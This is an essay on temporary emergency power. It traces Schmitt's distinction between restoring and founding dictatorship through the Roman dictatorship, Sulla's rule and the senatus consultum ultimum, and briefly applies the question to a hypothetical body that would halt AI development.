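# Temporary emergency power, from the Roman dictatorship to a halt on AI development: rule that restores an order and rule that founds one

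## What emergency power is and why its purpose matters

Emergency power is authority to act outside the ordinary legal limits to meet a danger. A government that holds it may temporarily confine people to their homes, ban marches, censor newspapers, search houses without a warrant or send soldiers into its own cities. About nine in ten of the world's constitutions contain rules for states of emergency, according to the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt in *State of Emergency*. Governments use these rules often. At the beginning of May 2020, early in the Covid pandemic, 99 countries were in a constitutional state of emergency.

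Governments want emergency power because divided government is slow. Most constitutional states split the work between a legislature, an executive and courts, which helps to stop bad ideas but also delays good ones. When an enemy army is a day's march from the capital, the government can't wait the weeks that a parliament normally spends on a bill. The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter wrote a book about this worry, and Ogden (1949), in *Book Reviews and Notices*, quotes its premise that democratic states have a system of government designed for "normal, peaceful conditions" and often unequal to a great national crisis.

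The usual remedy in an emergency is to let one person or a small group decide alone for a while. According to International IDEA's *Emergency Powers in Constitutions*, a guide from an intergovernmental body that advises on democratic institutions, this can involve limiting some rights (usually not all), reducing checks on the central executive, and even delaying elections. The stated aim of these measures is to restore normality.

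Whoever receives emergency power may keep it after the emergency ends. The holder commands the police and the army, and often tells everyone else how bad the emergency is. Orders that nobody can veto or delay are useful against an invader, but they are just as useful against citizens who want their ordinary government back. In their book chapter *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, Bjørnskov and Voigt call emergency rules paradoxical because they aim to re-establish the constitutional order by suspending it.

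### The terms, with a rowing club

Most of the vocabulary is easier to grasp on a small scale, so take a rowing club.

A constitution is the set of basic rules that determine who governs, how they come to office and what they may not do. A club's constitution, for example, might say that members elect a committee every spring, that the treasurer may spend up to £500 without asking anybody, and that changing a rule takes two thirds of the members. Most countries also make their constitution harder to change than an ordinary law, though Britain and New Zealand are well-known exceptions.

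Constituted power is power that a constitution grants and limits. The treasurer's power to spend up to £500 is an example, as are the powers of a parliament, a supreme court or a central bank. *Constituent power and its institutions* (Colón-Ríos, Hausteiner and colleagues, 2021) points out that none of these bodies created itself. Each exists because of a higher source, so none may rewrite its own terms. A treasurer who raises her own limit to £5,000 exceeds her power, even if she has good reasons.

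Constituent power is the power to make a constitution, and no existing constitution limits it. The people who founded the club in a pub had this power. They had not yet written any rules, so no rule set how many votes they needed. In modern political thought, this power belongs to the people as a whole. Loughlin, in *On constituent power*, treats a constitution as the expression of the people's power to make and remake the institutions that govern them.

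When two thirds of a parliament's members amend a constitution by the procedure it prescribes, they use a power that the constitution gave them, not constituent power. French legal doctrine calls this "derived" constituent power, but Colón-Ríos and colleagues class it as a constituted power. A parliament may therefore have the right to amend an article of the constitution without having the right to replace the whole constitution.

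A mandate is a task that someone gives to an office-holder, together with its limits. Suppose a committee sends a member to buy a second-hand boat for at most £2,000. She may choose the boat and negotiate the price, but she may not buy anything else. A mandate always comes from someone other than the person who carries it out, which is why the committee can complain if she exceeds hers.

Now suppose the river floods the boathouse. The secretary can't reach the committee, so she hires pumps for £3,000, which would normally break the rules. If the club's rules let her do this in a flood, she is using emergency power. The members then meet and allow her to keep spending what the repairs require until 30 June. The permission lapses on 1 July unless they have voted to renew it.

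That end date is a sunset clause, a provision that ends a power on a set date unless the people entitled to renew it do so. Such clauses are also common in ordinary legislation. The UK Parliament's glossary entry *Sunset clause* gives their purpose as letting Parliament decide on a law's merits again after a fixed period. The clause shifts the burden of finding votes from those who want to end the power to those who want to keep it.

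### Restoring an order and founding one

Holders of emergency power differ in what they are supposed to do with it. The standard terms for this difference come from *Dictatorship* (1921, English translation 2014) by the German constitutional lawyer Carl Schmitt. In these terms, "dictatorship" has an old technical meaning, concentrated power in a crisis, and does not imply that the holder is a tyrant.

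Commissarial dictatorship is exceptional power that an existing constitutional order gives someone for a set task, to protect or restore that order. The holder may break ordinary rules, but acts on a commission from someone else and has no right to stay in office once the task is complete.

Sovereign dictatorship is exceptional power that sets aside the existing order to create a new one, usually in the name of the people. Its holder claims to act for the constituent power, meaning the power to make a constitution, and so accepts no limit from the old constitution.

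Suppose a neighbour invades a small republic. Parliament appoints a general and tells her to repel the invasion and then go home. She requisitions lorries, closes newspapers that print troop movements and imposes a curfew on the border towns, all without asking a judge. Four months later the invader withdraws, the papers reopen, the courts resume work under the same laws as before, and the general goes back to her farm.

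The general might instead be ordered to write new laws, because the people behind her appointment believe that the old republic was rotten and that its weakness invited the attack. She takes the same lorries and imposes the same curfew, so a shopkeeper in a border town could live through the whole war without noticing which kind of general he had. He would find out when the invader left, because a general appointed to restore the old order would then be finished, while one appointed to found a new order would have barely started the main part of her job.

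The shopkeeper would also find it harder to judge whether the founding general had done her job. Anyone with a copy of the old constitution can check whether a general ordered to restore the republic has done so. But the only description of a new republic may be in the founding general's own head, so she can go on saying that it needs more work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt*, there is also no formal procedure through which the people could express a will after the old constitution has gone and before the new one is in force. The founding general can therefore claim to act for the people while they have no agreed way to contradict her.

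The distinction depends on the purpose of the measures, not on how harsh they are. Márquez (2025), in *Ancient Tyranny and Modern Dictatorship*, gives the Covid lockdowns as a modern example of commissarial power. They kept whole populations indoors, which few earlier emergencies had done, but governments imposed them to get through an epidemic, not to replace the constitution. Márquez looks at where the authority comes from. A dictator may receive the people's powers by explicit delegation, or may appropriate them and use the emergency as an excuse.

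Not everyone accepts that purpose separates the cases so neatly. In his essay *Dictatorship*, the political theorist Andreas Kalyvas argues that for over two thousand years the core of the concept has been preservation, in which rulers exceed the usual limits on power to save something under threat. That can be the republic, but it can equally be the nation, a class or a revolution. If he is right, the founding general can also say that she is saving the people, and that the old constitution was part of what endangered them.

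This is convincing as a description of how rulers talk. Almost nobody takes exceptional power without claiming to save something, so an observer learns very little from the claim itself. But what the holder claims to save matters a great deal. A constitution is a set of rules that existed before the crisis and that other people can read. "The people" or "the revolution" has no text, and the holder of the power usually ends up interpreting it. We should therefore ask whether the order an emergency ruler claims to protect already existed, in a form that someone else can point to.

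### How long, how much, and who says it is over

Besides an emergency power's purpose, it matters how long the power lasts, what it may change, and who decides that it is over. People who argue about such powers tend to run these three questions together. Bjørnskov and Voigt use a longer list, holding that every set of constitutional emergency rules must settle, at least implicitly, what conditions justify an emergency, who declares it, who ends it, who checks that the measures are legal, who exercises the powers, and what the extra powers are. Their list is useful for comparing constitutions, but the shorter list is mostly enough for deciding whether a power is really temporary.

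Duration gets the most attention, probably because a date is easy to write down. Lawmakers set many expiry dates during the pandemic. PeaceRep's *COVID-19, Emergency Legislation, and Sunset Clauses* records that most of Britain's Coronavirus Act was to expire after two years, with a possible six-month extension, and that the powers in one Irish act were to lapse after 9 November 2020 unless both houses of parliament resolved to continue them.

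An end date, however, does not limit what the holder may do before it arrives. Kalyvas finds this point in the seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius, who observed that a Roman dictator held office for a few months at most but had as much authority in that time as an absolute king. Grotius concluded that the dictator was a temporary sovereign. Even if he was wrong about that, a short term can still be dangerous. A general with thirty days and the authority to rewrite the electoral law could settle who wins the next five elections. She is a much greater danger to the constitution than a general who may stay for years but has authority only over troops in the field.

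The scope of an emergency power depends most on whether its measures outlast it. A curfew leaves no lasting change in the law once it is lifted, but a new constitution, a purge of the judges or a transfer of land stays in place after the person who ordered it leaves office, even if that person leaves on time. Scope also depends on how soon anyone can effectively object. Levinson and Balkin's *Constitutional Dictatorship* defines its subject as a power to make and apply binding decisions "unhindered by timely legal checks". The word "timely" matters because a court may strike down an internment order only after the prisoner has already served three years.

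Someone also has to decide when the danger has passed. This can be hard to judge, because an invader may retreat only as far as the next river and an epidemic may come back in the winter. If the holder of the power decides, any limit on its duration is little more than the holder's promise. Bjørnskov and Voigt therefore think it reasonable to give someone else the power to end the emergency. Constitutions have moved some way in this direction. The share of surveyed constitutions that provided for a set term and for the legislature's consent to an extension rose from just under 19 percent in 1979 to about 36 percent in 2017.

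Sunset clauses don't solve the problem, because whoever can renew the powers can decide that the emergency continues. Requiring parliament to vote every six months is a serious check if parliament is independent, but a formality if a general with emergency powers chose its members. Parliament must also remain in place to end the emergency. Rulers have sometimes used a state of emergency to dissolve the legislature overseeing them, yet in 2017 only 15 percent of constitutional emergency provisions explicitly prohibited this.

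So a minister who defends a measure as "only temporary" has answered only one of the three questions. In practice, the answers affect each other. Bjørnskov and Voigt find in *State of Emergency* that countries take longer to return to their earlier condition when a declaration offers the executive more additional power. Wider powers seem to prolong an emergency, whatever end date the drafters set.

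None of the three answers alone determines whether a power is commissarial or sovereign. Schmitt's model of a sovereign dictatorship was a national assembly that governs without legal limits between a revolution and the new constitution. Such an assembly may finish in a year and disband, but its temporary power is still sovereign because it creates a new order.

People now ask these questions about an actor that does not yet exist, one that would halt the development of AI. Some of those who fear that developers will lose control of very capable AI systems want someone to stop development by law, treaty or force, and a few imagine doing it in one decisive step, a "pivotal act". The actor, whether a state, a company or an international body, would need power over laboratories, and perhaps over other governments, that no ordinary law confers. It would need that power until the danger had passed,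 and nobody can say when that would be. It might hold the power on a commission that someone could withdraw, like the general who goes home, or it might have to build a new world order to maintain the halt.

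## How the Roman dictatorship worked, 501 to 202 BC

The dictator of the Roman Republic is the oldest well-recorded example of a general who gives up power and goes home. By tradition the Romans drove out their last king around 509 BC and gave his powers to two consuls, whom the citizens elected for one year. Each consul held imperium, the power to command armies and enforce the law, and each could veto the other. Dividing power this way made a new king unlikely, but it could also paralyse the city when an enemy was close, or leave nobody in Rome with the authority for a necessary job while both consuls were away fighting. On such occasions the Romans appointed a dictator, an extra magistrate with no equal colleague to veto him.

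Rome had no written constitution, and most of its rules were customs, so the historian Bret Devereaux, in *The Roman Dictatorship*, works out how the office functioned from what some eighty dictators did. This is hard to establish for the early dictators, because most of the stories come from Livy's *Ab urbe condita*, a history of Rome that he began almost five hundred years after the first dictator. Lukas van den Berge, in *Roman Dictatorship*, writes that Livy aimed more to supply examples of good and bad citizenship than to record events, though recent scholars credit Livy with more facts than their predecessors did. Sulla and Caesar also revived the title in the first century BC for much larger powers, and Díaz Fernández (2023), in *Mark B. Wilson, Dictator*, a review of the main modern study, warns that their example distorted what later writers said about the older office.

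### From the Senate's advice to the resignation

An appointment usually began in the Senate, the council that advised the magistrates. It recommended that the consuls name a dictator. The consuls could legally ignore this advice, but Devereaux finds only one year, 431 BC, in which they tried, and the tribunes of the plebs made them give way. (The tribunes were officers whom the plebeians, the citizens outside the old patrician families, elected to protect them.)

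One of the consuls then chose the dictator, and if the two disagreed, they drew lots for the right to choose. A consul could name almost anyone except himself, so one who wanted to be dictator had to persuade his colleague to name him. In 249 BC Publius Claudius Pulcher, angry that the Senate wanted a dictator after his failures in command, named his former slave Claudius Glicia, who could not have stood for any regular high office. Glicia had to resign, but the official list of magistrates kept his name because the appointment had been valid.

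The consul spoke the nomination alone and at night. Mark Wilson suggests that the strange hour emphasised how much the office differed from others, according to the Bryn Mawr Classical Review of his *Dictator* (2022). One of the citizens' assemblies, the comitia curiata, might then confirm the dictator's imperium, but historians know of no case in which it refused.

Every dictator had a causa, the stated task for which the consul appointed him.

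| Causa | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| rei gerundae | "For the business to be done", in practice usually a war | Titus Larcius, 501 BC |
| seditionis sedandae | Ending civil unrest | Publius Manlius Capitolinus, 368 BC |
| clavi figendi | Driving a nail into the wall of Jupiter's temple, a rite against plague | Lucius Manlius Imperiosus, 363 BC |
| feriarum constituendarum | Establishing a religious festival | Publius Valerius Poplicola, 344 BC |
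| senatus legendi | Refilling the Senate after the defeat at Cannae | Marcus Fabius Buteo, 216 BC |
| ludorum faciendorum | Holding the public games | Titus Manlius Torquatus, 208 BC |
| comitiorum habendorum | Presiding over elections in the consuls' absence | Gaius Servilius Geminus, 202 BC |

A dictator could have more than one causa. Torquatus, for instance, held both the games and the elections. The Romans may have used these exact formulas only from 368 BC on, in which case later writers supplied them for the earlier dictators.

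The Romans appointed some dictators only to drive in a ritual nail, because the rite needed a man with imperium and the consuls might be weeks away. Limited jobs like this became most of what dictators did. Key to Umbria's *Roman Republic* gives Wilson's counts for the third century. Of the twelve dictators between 300 and 220 BC, only one is recorded as commanding an army. Another twelve held office between 220 and 200 BC, and eight of them presided over elections. Cicero wrote in the first century BC that a dictator was for serious wars or civil disorder, but the historian Timothy Cornell argues that the Romans rarely followed that rule when they used the office most.

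A dictator had almost complete power within his causa, the task he was appointed to do, but he needed a further commission to act outside it. Wilson finds that dictators went beyond their first task in two ways. They might receive an additional job, usually military, or accept a request to do something different, such as holding elections or proposing laws.

The dictator's first act was to choose a deputy, the magister equitum or master of the horse. He could give the deputy orders but could not dismiss him, and the deputy's office ended when the dictator's did. Attendants called lictors walked ahead of senior magistrates and carried the fasces, bundles of rods that stood for the power to punish. A consul had 12 lictors, the master of the horse had six, and the dictator had 24, though Devereaux thinks only 12 accompanied the dictator inside the city boundary.

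The consuls, the praetors, who ranked just below them, and the tribunes all stayed in office under a dictator. The consuls and praetors took his orders, but by the third century BC the tribunes were outside his control. Ancient writers disagree about this. The Greek historian Polybius, in the second century BC, wrote that all magistracies except the tribunate dissolved as soon as Rome had a dictator, and Cicero gave a similar account. Devereaux thinks they were wrong, and the recorded cases support him.

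Easton (2010), in *A New Perspective on the Early Roman Dictatorship, 501-300 B.C*, goes further and denies that the early dictator outranked the consuls. He counts seventeen dictatorships during the Second Samnite War (327 to 304 BC) and finds that these dictators served as additional commanders or did the consuls' work in the city. He argues that later Romans read Sulla's absolute power back into the earlier office. Easton is persuasive about what dictators were for, but less convincing about their rank. Polybius described a dictator with 24 lictors and an independent command several decades before Sulla took the title, so the idea of a dictator who outranked the consuls can't come entirely from Sulla.

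The dictator resigned when he had done the job. Nobody had to dismiss him, and the ordinary magistrates simply carried on without a superior.

### Cincinnatus, Valerius and Fabius

The most famous dictator is Lucius Quinctius Cincinnatus. In 458 BC, according to the traditional story, an enemy army had trapped a consul and his troops near Mount Algidus, south-east of Rome. The Senate's messengers found Cincinnatus working on his farm. He raised an army, rescued the consul and resigned after fifteen days. In 439 BC he, or perhaps a relative, became dictator to deal with trouble inside the city and resigned after 21 days.

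Most historians accept that Cincinnatus existed but doubt some of the details because they fit a moral tale so neatly. The story is better evidence of what later Romans expected from a dictator than of what happened in 458 BC. Devereaux points out that dictators normally resigned, though Cincinnatus did so exceptionally quickly.

Manius Valerius was dictator in 494 BC, when Rome was at war and the plebeians were in open protest, largely over debt. He defeated the enemy and then urged the Senate to compromise with the plebeians, but the senators refused. Valerius replied that a dictator's powers could not settle a quarrel among citizens, and he resigned early, to the plebeians' applause. If the story is true, he declined to use his emergency powers for a reform he believed in.

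Livy's account of what a dictator told the Senate seven years after the first dictatorship may not be true. Livy was unsure even who the first dictator had been. Earlier historians gave two names, Titus Larcius and a Manius Valerius, and he preferred Larcius because Larcius had already been consul. If Livy had to work out the first dictator's name this way, he probably did not have a reliable report of what a later one said.

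The evidence for Quintus Fabius Maximus is much firmer, because the historian Polybius was born only about two decades after the events. In 217 BC the Carthaginian general Hannibal destroyed a Roman army at Lake Trasimene and killed one of the consuls. Fabius then became dictator, perhaps by a direct vote of the people instead of a consul's nomination. The people also took away his choice of deputy and imposed Marcus Minucius by law.

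Fabius refused to meet Hannibal in battle and destroyed the crops and supplies that the invaders needed. Minucius wanted to fight, and the assembly voted him powers equal to the dictator's. He soon got into trouble at Geronium, and Fabius had to rescue him. Rome abandoned the strategy of delay and in 216 BC suffered a terrible defeat at Cannae. The Romans later regarded undermining Fabius as a disaster.

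So voters could still check a Roman dictator by reducing his authority, even in the middle of a war, though in this case they probably used that power badly.

### Why historians count differently

Devereaux estimates that about 70 men served roughly 85 terms as dictator between 501 and 202 BC. Wilson's *Dictator* also gives a figure of at least 85. Van den Berge, who relies on Wilson's catalogue, counts 88, made up of Larcius and 87 successors. Marc de Wilde, a Dutch legal historian, uses a figure of 94 recorded dictators.

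Much of the difference between 85 and 94 depends on where the count stops. Sulla held one dictatorship and Caesar four. Adding these to 85 gives 90, the figure Kalyvas gives for the whole period from 501 to 44 BC. The rest probably comes from doubtful cases. Livy's account of much of the third century is lost, and three dictators of that time appear only in scattered references elsewhere. Some ancient writers also called Minucius a dictator because his powers were equal to the dictator's. No important conclusion depends on which number is right, but a historian who quotes 94 may be including men who held a very different office.

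### Did the term end after six months?

According to many modern accounts, a dictator could serve for at most six months. This idea owes much of its authority to Theodor Mommsen, the nineteenth-century German scholar who tried to set out Roman public law as a consistent system. As Van den Berge summarises Mommsen's rule, a dictator left office after six months or when the term of the consul who had appointed him ended, whichever came first. A dictator appointed one month before the end of the consular year would thus have served for at most one month.

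The idea of a six-month limit predates Mommsen. A speaker in Livy asks who would be content with "a six months' dictatorship". In Cassius Dio's *Roman History*, written in the third century AD, a senator declares that the ancestors never appointed a dictator for longer than that. But both lines come from speeches in histories written centuries after the office had lapsed.

De Wilde instead compared the supposed six-month limit with the recorded terms. Six of the 94 dictators he examined stayed significantly longer, and no surviving author reports that anyone objected. He concludes that there was no absolute limit, only a principle that a dictator should not stay longer than necessary. Wilson calls the six-month term a myth, though he allows that the first dictators may have had such a limit. He argues that it fell into disuse because they set the example of resigning as soon as they had finished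 their task.

The sources' silence is weak evidence because so much of the record is missing, and one passage in Livy suggests that the six-month term had some significance. After Cannae, Marcus Fabius Buteo complained that he was receiving six months of power although he had not been appointed to conduct a war. He refilled the Senate and resigned at once. His complaint makes most sense if six months was a familiar grant for military dictators. It doesn't show that their power lapsed automatically on the last day, and the six long terms suggest that it did not. Devereaux still gives the traditional rule that a dictator served for six months or until his task was done, whichever came first, but the evidence for the six-month limit is much weaker than the evidence that the office ended with the task.

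If the task set the limit, the dictator himself usually announced that the emergency was over. He could have delayed the announcement to keep his power, but most tasks were easy to check. Anyone in Rome could see whether the elections had taken place, the nail was in the wall or the enemy had left. Wilson examined 66 cases and found one dictator who tried to stay in office beyond his mandate, probably Lucius Manlius Imperiosus. He took office in 363 BC to drive in the nail and then started to recruit an army. In Livy's account, all the tribunes opposed him, and he resigned.

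### Dictators who changed the constitution

Machiavelli and many later admirers of the office believed that a dictator could not alter the constitution. Nomi Claire Lazar disputes this. In *The Rule of Law and the Roman Dictatorship* (2009) she calls the dictatorship "widely cited but ill understood", and van den Berge reports that she identifies seven dictators who passed laws that significantly changed the structure of government.

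Devereaux, on the other hand, insists that no dictator could make a law on his own. Both are right, because a dictator could summon an assembly and propose a law, as a consul could, but it needed the citizens' vote to pass. The best-known law passed this way is named after Quintus Hortensius, who proposed it as dictator around 287 BC. It made the resolutions of the plebeians binding on all Romans.

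Dictators could alter the structure of the Republic if the assembly agreed, as Lazar's seven examples show. Devereaux wrongly infers that they couldn't from the fact that they couldn't legislate alone.

This makes the Roman case less tidy than the textbook contrast between restoring an order and founding one. Hortensius changed the constitution, but he did so by putting a law to the voters, as consuls and tribunes did, at a time when Rome had no separate procedure for amending its basic rules. His power was still constituted power, and the voters could have rejected the law. The dictatorship remained commissarial even when the old order came out of the crisis with new rules.

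### Why no dictator seized power

None of the dictators between 501 and 202 BC took over the state, and Devereaux uses this record to argue that the office worked. The record is good, but it makes the office look a little better than it was. A dictator appointed to preside over an election had no army and left office within days, so his failure to become a tyrant is almost no evidence for the argument. After 300 BC only three dictators seem to have commanded armies: Aulus Atilius Calatinus in 249, Fabius in 217 and Marcus Junius Pera in 216. Most of the military dictatorships date from earlier centuries, for which the evidence is worse.

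Still, there were dozens of dictators, and the lack of even a legend about a successful usurper needs explaining. Neither the time limit nor the ban on changing the constitution seems to have existed in the strict form assumed by the older explanation, which was that the Romans strictly enforced both.

Benjamin Straumann offers a better legal explanation. New Rambler Review's *The Safety of the People Is the Supreme Law* sets out his argument that constitutional law bound the Roman emergency office. By constitutional law he means rules that govern how people exercise political power and are harder to change than other rules. Custom can supply such rules, so his argument holds even without the six-month limit, but it does not explain why powerful men obeyed.

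In *The Dictator's Trust* (2012), De Wilde argues that moral and religious norms restrained dictators as much as formal rules did. He emphasises fides, a Latin word for good faith, or the duty to honour the trust that others have placed in you. Cicero called fides "the foundation of justice". It was also a goddess, with a temple close to Jupiter's on the Capitol, and Romans grew up on stories about it. In one of them, a schoolmaster from the besieged town of Falerii brings his pupils to the Roman general Camillus as hostages. Camillus has the man stripped and gives the children whips to drive him home. The townspeople are so impressed that they surrender.

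Wilson's explanation is similar. As Díaz Fernández summarises it, the system depended on need and trust. The consul looked for the man most likely to solve the problem, not the one with the grandest name, and the community trusted him to resign afterwards, as custom required.

Good faith (*fides*) surely mattered, but most of the evidence for it comes from Livy and other writers who wanted to show how honourable the early Romans had been. They would have written much the same stories whether or not *fides* was what kept dictators in line.

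Devereaux relies less on anyone's character. The Roman army of the period was a militia of citizens who served for a campaign, returned to their farms, and voted in the assemblies. A dictator who wanted to abolish the assemblies would have had to lead their own members against them, after knowing these soldiers for only a few months. The other magistrates were still in office and had good reason to stop obeying him if he refused to leave. The tribunes had a duty to protect the people and could obstruct nearly everything. The Bryn Mawr reviewer considers the lack of a loyal army debatable, since a popular general might win his men over quickly. Even so, he would have faced opposition from the other magistrates and the tribunes.

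Personal ambition also gave dictators a reason to resign early. A Roman politician gained more prestige by solving a crisis quickly and making a show of giving up power than by staying for the last weeks of a short appointment.

The army and the magistrates who stayed in office probably explain most of the record, because they would have kept even a dishonest dictator from usurping power, whereas fides explains only the honest ones. Trust explains why the Romans dared to create the office again and again. They could trust a dictator partly because it would have been so hard for him to betray them.

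### A weapon against the plebs?

Dionysius of Halicarnassus, a Greek historian who lived in Rome in the late first century BC, gave a darker account of the dictatorship's origin, in which the patricians created it to break the resistance of the poor, who were in debt and wanted relief. He called the dictatorship a tyranny that people chose, and he has a senator promise that a dictator "will cut off the diseased part of the city". Livy also reports that the plebeians felt great fear when they first saw the axes carried before a dictator. Under the consuls, a citizen could appeal to the people against a punishment or hope that the other consul would intervene, but Livy writes that citizens could only obey a dictator.

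Kalyvas builds on these passages to describe the dictatorship as a patrician weapon, above all in the first two centuries of the Republic, and notes how often ancient authors compared the office to medicine. That comparison makes protest a disease and the dictator its doctor, which implies that the protesters have no grievance anyone needs to answer.

The stories about individual dictators do not fit this view well. Wilson finds that dictators who dealt with civil conflicts mostly acted as arbitrators, promoting reforms and punishing the leaders of a revolt but not their followers. Valerius sided with the plebeians on compromise. In 368 BC Camillus tried to force the plebeians to give way, but his successor, Publius Manlius Capitolinus, had to settle the dispute with major concessions. Hortensius gave the plebeians a law they wanted. Dionysius also wrote after Sulla had used the title while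 killing his opponents, which may well have coloured his view of the first dictators. None of this applies to the many dictators appointed to hold an election or drive in a nail.

But Kalyvas is right about who controlled the appointment. The Senate decided that there was a crisis and a consul chose the dictator, and for most of the fifth century BC nearly all senators and consuls were patricians. They could treat a protest over debt as a danger to the state, while debtors had no similar way to declare an emergency against their creditors. A dictator who restored order also restored the law of debt, unless, like Valerius, he asked the Senate to change it.

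## How Sulla and Caesar turned the office into permanent rule, 82 to 44 BC

After the dictator Gaius Servilius Geminus presided over the elections of 202 BC, the Romans appointed no other dictator for 120 years. Van den Berge thinks an emergency commander at Rome seemed less necessary once their wars had moved to Greece, Africa, Spain and Syria. The Senate could leave a distant war to a proconsul, who held a consul's powers without being consul. He had no colleague to veto him, so he ruled his province much as a dictator would have.

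This explains why the Romans stopped appointing dictators to lead armies, but most of the last dictators had only presided over elections. Distant wars should have made election dictators more useful, since a consul in Greece could not easily come back to Rome to hold a vote. But the Senate usually had one of the consuls return in time.

### The Senate's final decree

In 121 BC the Senate found a substitute for the dictatorship for dealing with trouble inside the city. It passed a decree telling the consuls to see that the republic came to no harm. Historians call this the *senatus consultum ultimum*, or final decree, after a phrase of Caesar's. The first target was Gaius Gracchus, a former tribune whose reforms had angered much of the Senate. The consul Lucius Opimius gathered armed men and attacked, and by Plutarch's count about three thousand people died, including Gracchus.

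Through the decree, the Senate encouraged the existing consuls to use force rather than creating a new official. It set them no task narrower than the safety of the state and no point at which they had to stop. The decree's legal effect was uncertain, because the Senate could only advise. Defenders thought it justified killing citizens without trial, while opponents replied that the Senate had no authority to take away a citizen's right to appeal to the people.

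A consul who relied on such a decree therefore found out only afterwards whether he had acted legally. A court acquitted Opimius. But Cicero, as consul in 63 BC, executed five members of Catiline's conspiracy under a decree of this kind, and in 58 a hostile tribune drove him into exile for it.

The decree also gave the consuls no soldiers. That mattered little against a crowd, but a general with legions could ignore the decree, as Caesar did when the Senate passed it against him in January 49 BC.

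### How Sulla became dictator

Lucius Cornelius Sulla first captured Rome in 88 BC, when he was consul. His enemies had taken away his command against Mithridates, king of Pontus in what is now northern Turkey, and he marched his army into the city to recover the command. He then went east to fight Mithridates, and his opponents took over Rome. In the spring of 83 he landed in Italy with the same army, and by November 82 he had won the civil war.

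Both consuls of 82 were dead, so neither could hold the election for their successors. The customary remedy was an interrex, who served for five days and whose only job was to hold that election. Sulla told the Senate to choose one, and it chose Lucius Valerius Flaccus. According to Appian's *Civil Wars*, a Greek history from the second century AD, the senators expected Flaccus to hold the election, but Sulla wrote to him recommending a dictator with no fixed term, who would serve until Rome, Italy and the government were on a firm footing, and at the end of the letter suggested himself for the post.

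Flaccus put to the assembly a law that historians call the lex Valeria. It ordered him to name Sulla dictator and himself master of the horse. It also gave Sulla a causa that no dictator had held before, *legibus scribundis et rei publicae constituendae*, "for writing laws and reconstituting the republic".

*The lex Valeria and Sulla's Empowerment as Dictator (82-79 BCE)* (Vervaet 2004) notes that Flaccus first obtained clearance from the Senate and from the augurs, the priests who interpreted the gods' signs. Devereaux, however, points out that an interrex had no authority to name a dictator or propose such a law, and that Sulla's soldiers were killing his opponents by the thousand, so the assembly knew it had to approve the law. Sulla clearly cared about legal forms, but that does not make the assembly's consent any more genuine.

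The new office had little in common with the old one:

| | Dictators before 202 BC | Sulla |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | A consul named him, usually on the Senate's advice | An interrex named him, as a special law required |
| Term | Until he finished his task, with six months as the customary limit | Until he decided that he had finished |
| Legislation | He could propose laws, but the assembly had to pass them | His own acts had the force of law |
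| Tribunes | They could obstruct him, at least by the third century | They had no power over him |
| Scope | One stated task, often a small one | The whole constitution, command of every Roman army, and power to execute citizens without appeal |

Vervaet (2018), in *The Date, Modalities and Legacy of Sulla's Abdication of His Dictatorship*, argues that Sulla's open-ended term followed the older rule in theory, though it looks like his sharpest break with custom. Dictators had always been expected to resign when they completed their causa, the task they were appointed to do. But Sulla's causa was to reconstitute the republic, and the rule was nearly useless because only he could say when he had done so.

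### The proscriptions and the new constitution

Sulla began killing his enemies before he became dictator, and Rome then ratified everything he had done as consul and proconsul. Under his system, known as proscription, he published his enemies' names, paid people to kill or inform on them, confiscated their property and threatened anyone who hid them. Appian reports that he listed about forty senators and 1,600 knights, the wealthy class below the Senate. Another ancient writer, Valerius Maximus, gives 4,700 names. Mommsen thought the two figures were compatible, because Sulla kept adding names for months and included people who were neither senators nor knights.

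People also used the lists to take land they wanted. Sulla had set 1 June 81 BC as the last day for proscriptions and sales. Some months later, killers murdered a rich landowner named Sextus Roscius, and Sulla's freedman Chrysogonus bought the estate as if Roscius had been on the list. According to Plutarch, Chrysogonus paid 2,000 drachmas for property worth 1.5 million. When Roscius's son complained, he was tried for murdering his father. Cicero, then 26, defended him and won, but was careful to say that Sulla had been too busy to notice.

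Sulla rewrote the rules of government. He added about 300 knights to the Senate, set the order in which politicians could hold the main offices, and made them wait ten years before holding the same office again. He greatly reduced the tribunes' powers and banned former tribunes from all other offices, so ambitious men stopped wanting the job. He also gave senators sole control of the juries.

One of Sulla's own commanders, Quintus Lucretius Ofella, tested the new rules by standing for consul without having held the lower offices. Sulla had him killed in the Forum. He then warned the people with a story about a farmer who twice stopped ploughing to pick fleas out of his shirt and burned the shirt when they bit him again.

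### Sulla resigned, but the old order did not return

Sulla eventually gave up the dictatorship. He dismissed his lictors and his bodyguard, offered to explain his actions to anybody who asked, and walked about the Forum with a few friends. He later retired to his estate at Cumae, near Naples, and died in 78 BC. Appian found it almost incredible that a man with so many enemies would give up power voluntarily.

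Historians disagree about when Sulla resigned the dictatorship. François Hinard argued for 1 June 81, which would keep Sulla within the traditional six months, and Ernst Badian for 1 January 80. Vervaet prefers early 79. Inscriptions from 80, when Sulla was consul for the second time, never include the title of dictator, which favours an earlier date. Vervaet replies that Sulla wanted to look like an ordinary consul that year while keeping the dictatorship in reserve. Appian says that he held both offices, and Sulla was still directing a siege at Volaterrae several months after June 81. Vervaet's date is therefore more likely, which would mean that Sulla was dictator for a little over two years.

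Sulla's resignation was real. In 79 the voters elected Marcus Aemilius Lepidus as consul against his wishes, and Sulla did no more than complain. But the republic had changed since before the war. Its tribunes were weak, Sulla had chosen many of its senators, and the sons of the men he had proscribed could not stand for office. Soldiers from 23 legions had received land, much of it confiscated from Italian towns. Appian adds that Sulla had freed more than 10,000 slaves of the proscribed, who now lived in Rome as citizens and carried his family name.

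All these people needed Sulla's settlement to last. The veterans could keep their farms only if nobody reversed the confiscations, so they had good reason to defend his arrangements after he retired and after he died. Sulla could therefore leave office without putting much of his work at risk.

A dictator could resign without restoring the old constitution. When Cincinnatus left office, the same laws applied as before. Sulla also resigned, but the constitution he left behind was largely his own design. He probably believed he was returning Rome to an older and better form of government in which the Senate led. Vervaet takes that aim seriously, and it would explain why Sulla resigned. But Sulla had decided for himself which parts of the past to bring back, and the Romans who disagreed were mostly dead, in exile or too frightened to object. Carl Schmitt later saw the contrast between the early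 dictators and Sulla and Caesar as a first hint of his own distinction between commissarial and sovereign dictatorship.

Romans began to undo Sulla's settlement almost at once. Lepidus called for the repeal of Sulla's laws, then raised an army and was defeated. Devereaux writes that key provisions were gone before Sulla died, but the clearest repeals came later. In 75 BC a new law let former tribunes stand for higher office again. In 70 the consuls Pompey and Crassus, who had both fought for Sulla, restored the tribunes' other powers, and senators lost their monopoly of the juries in the same year. The larger Senate and the fixed order of offices survived.

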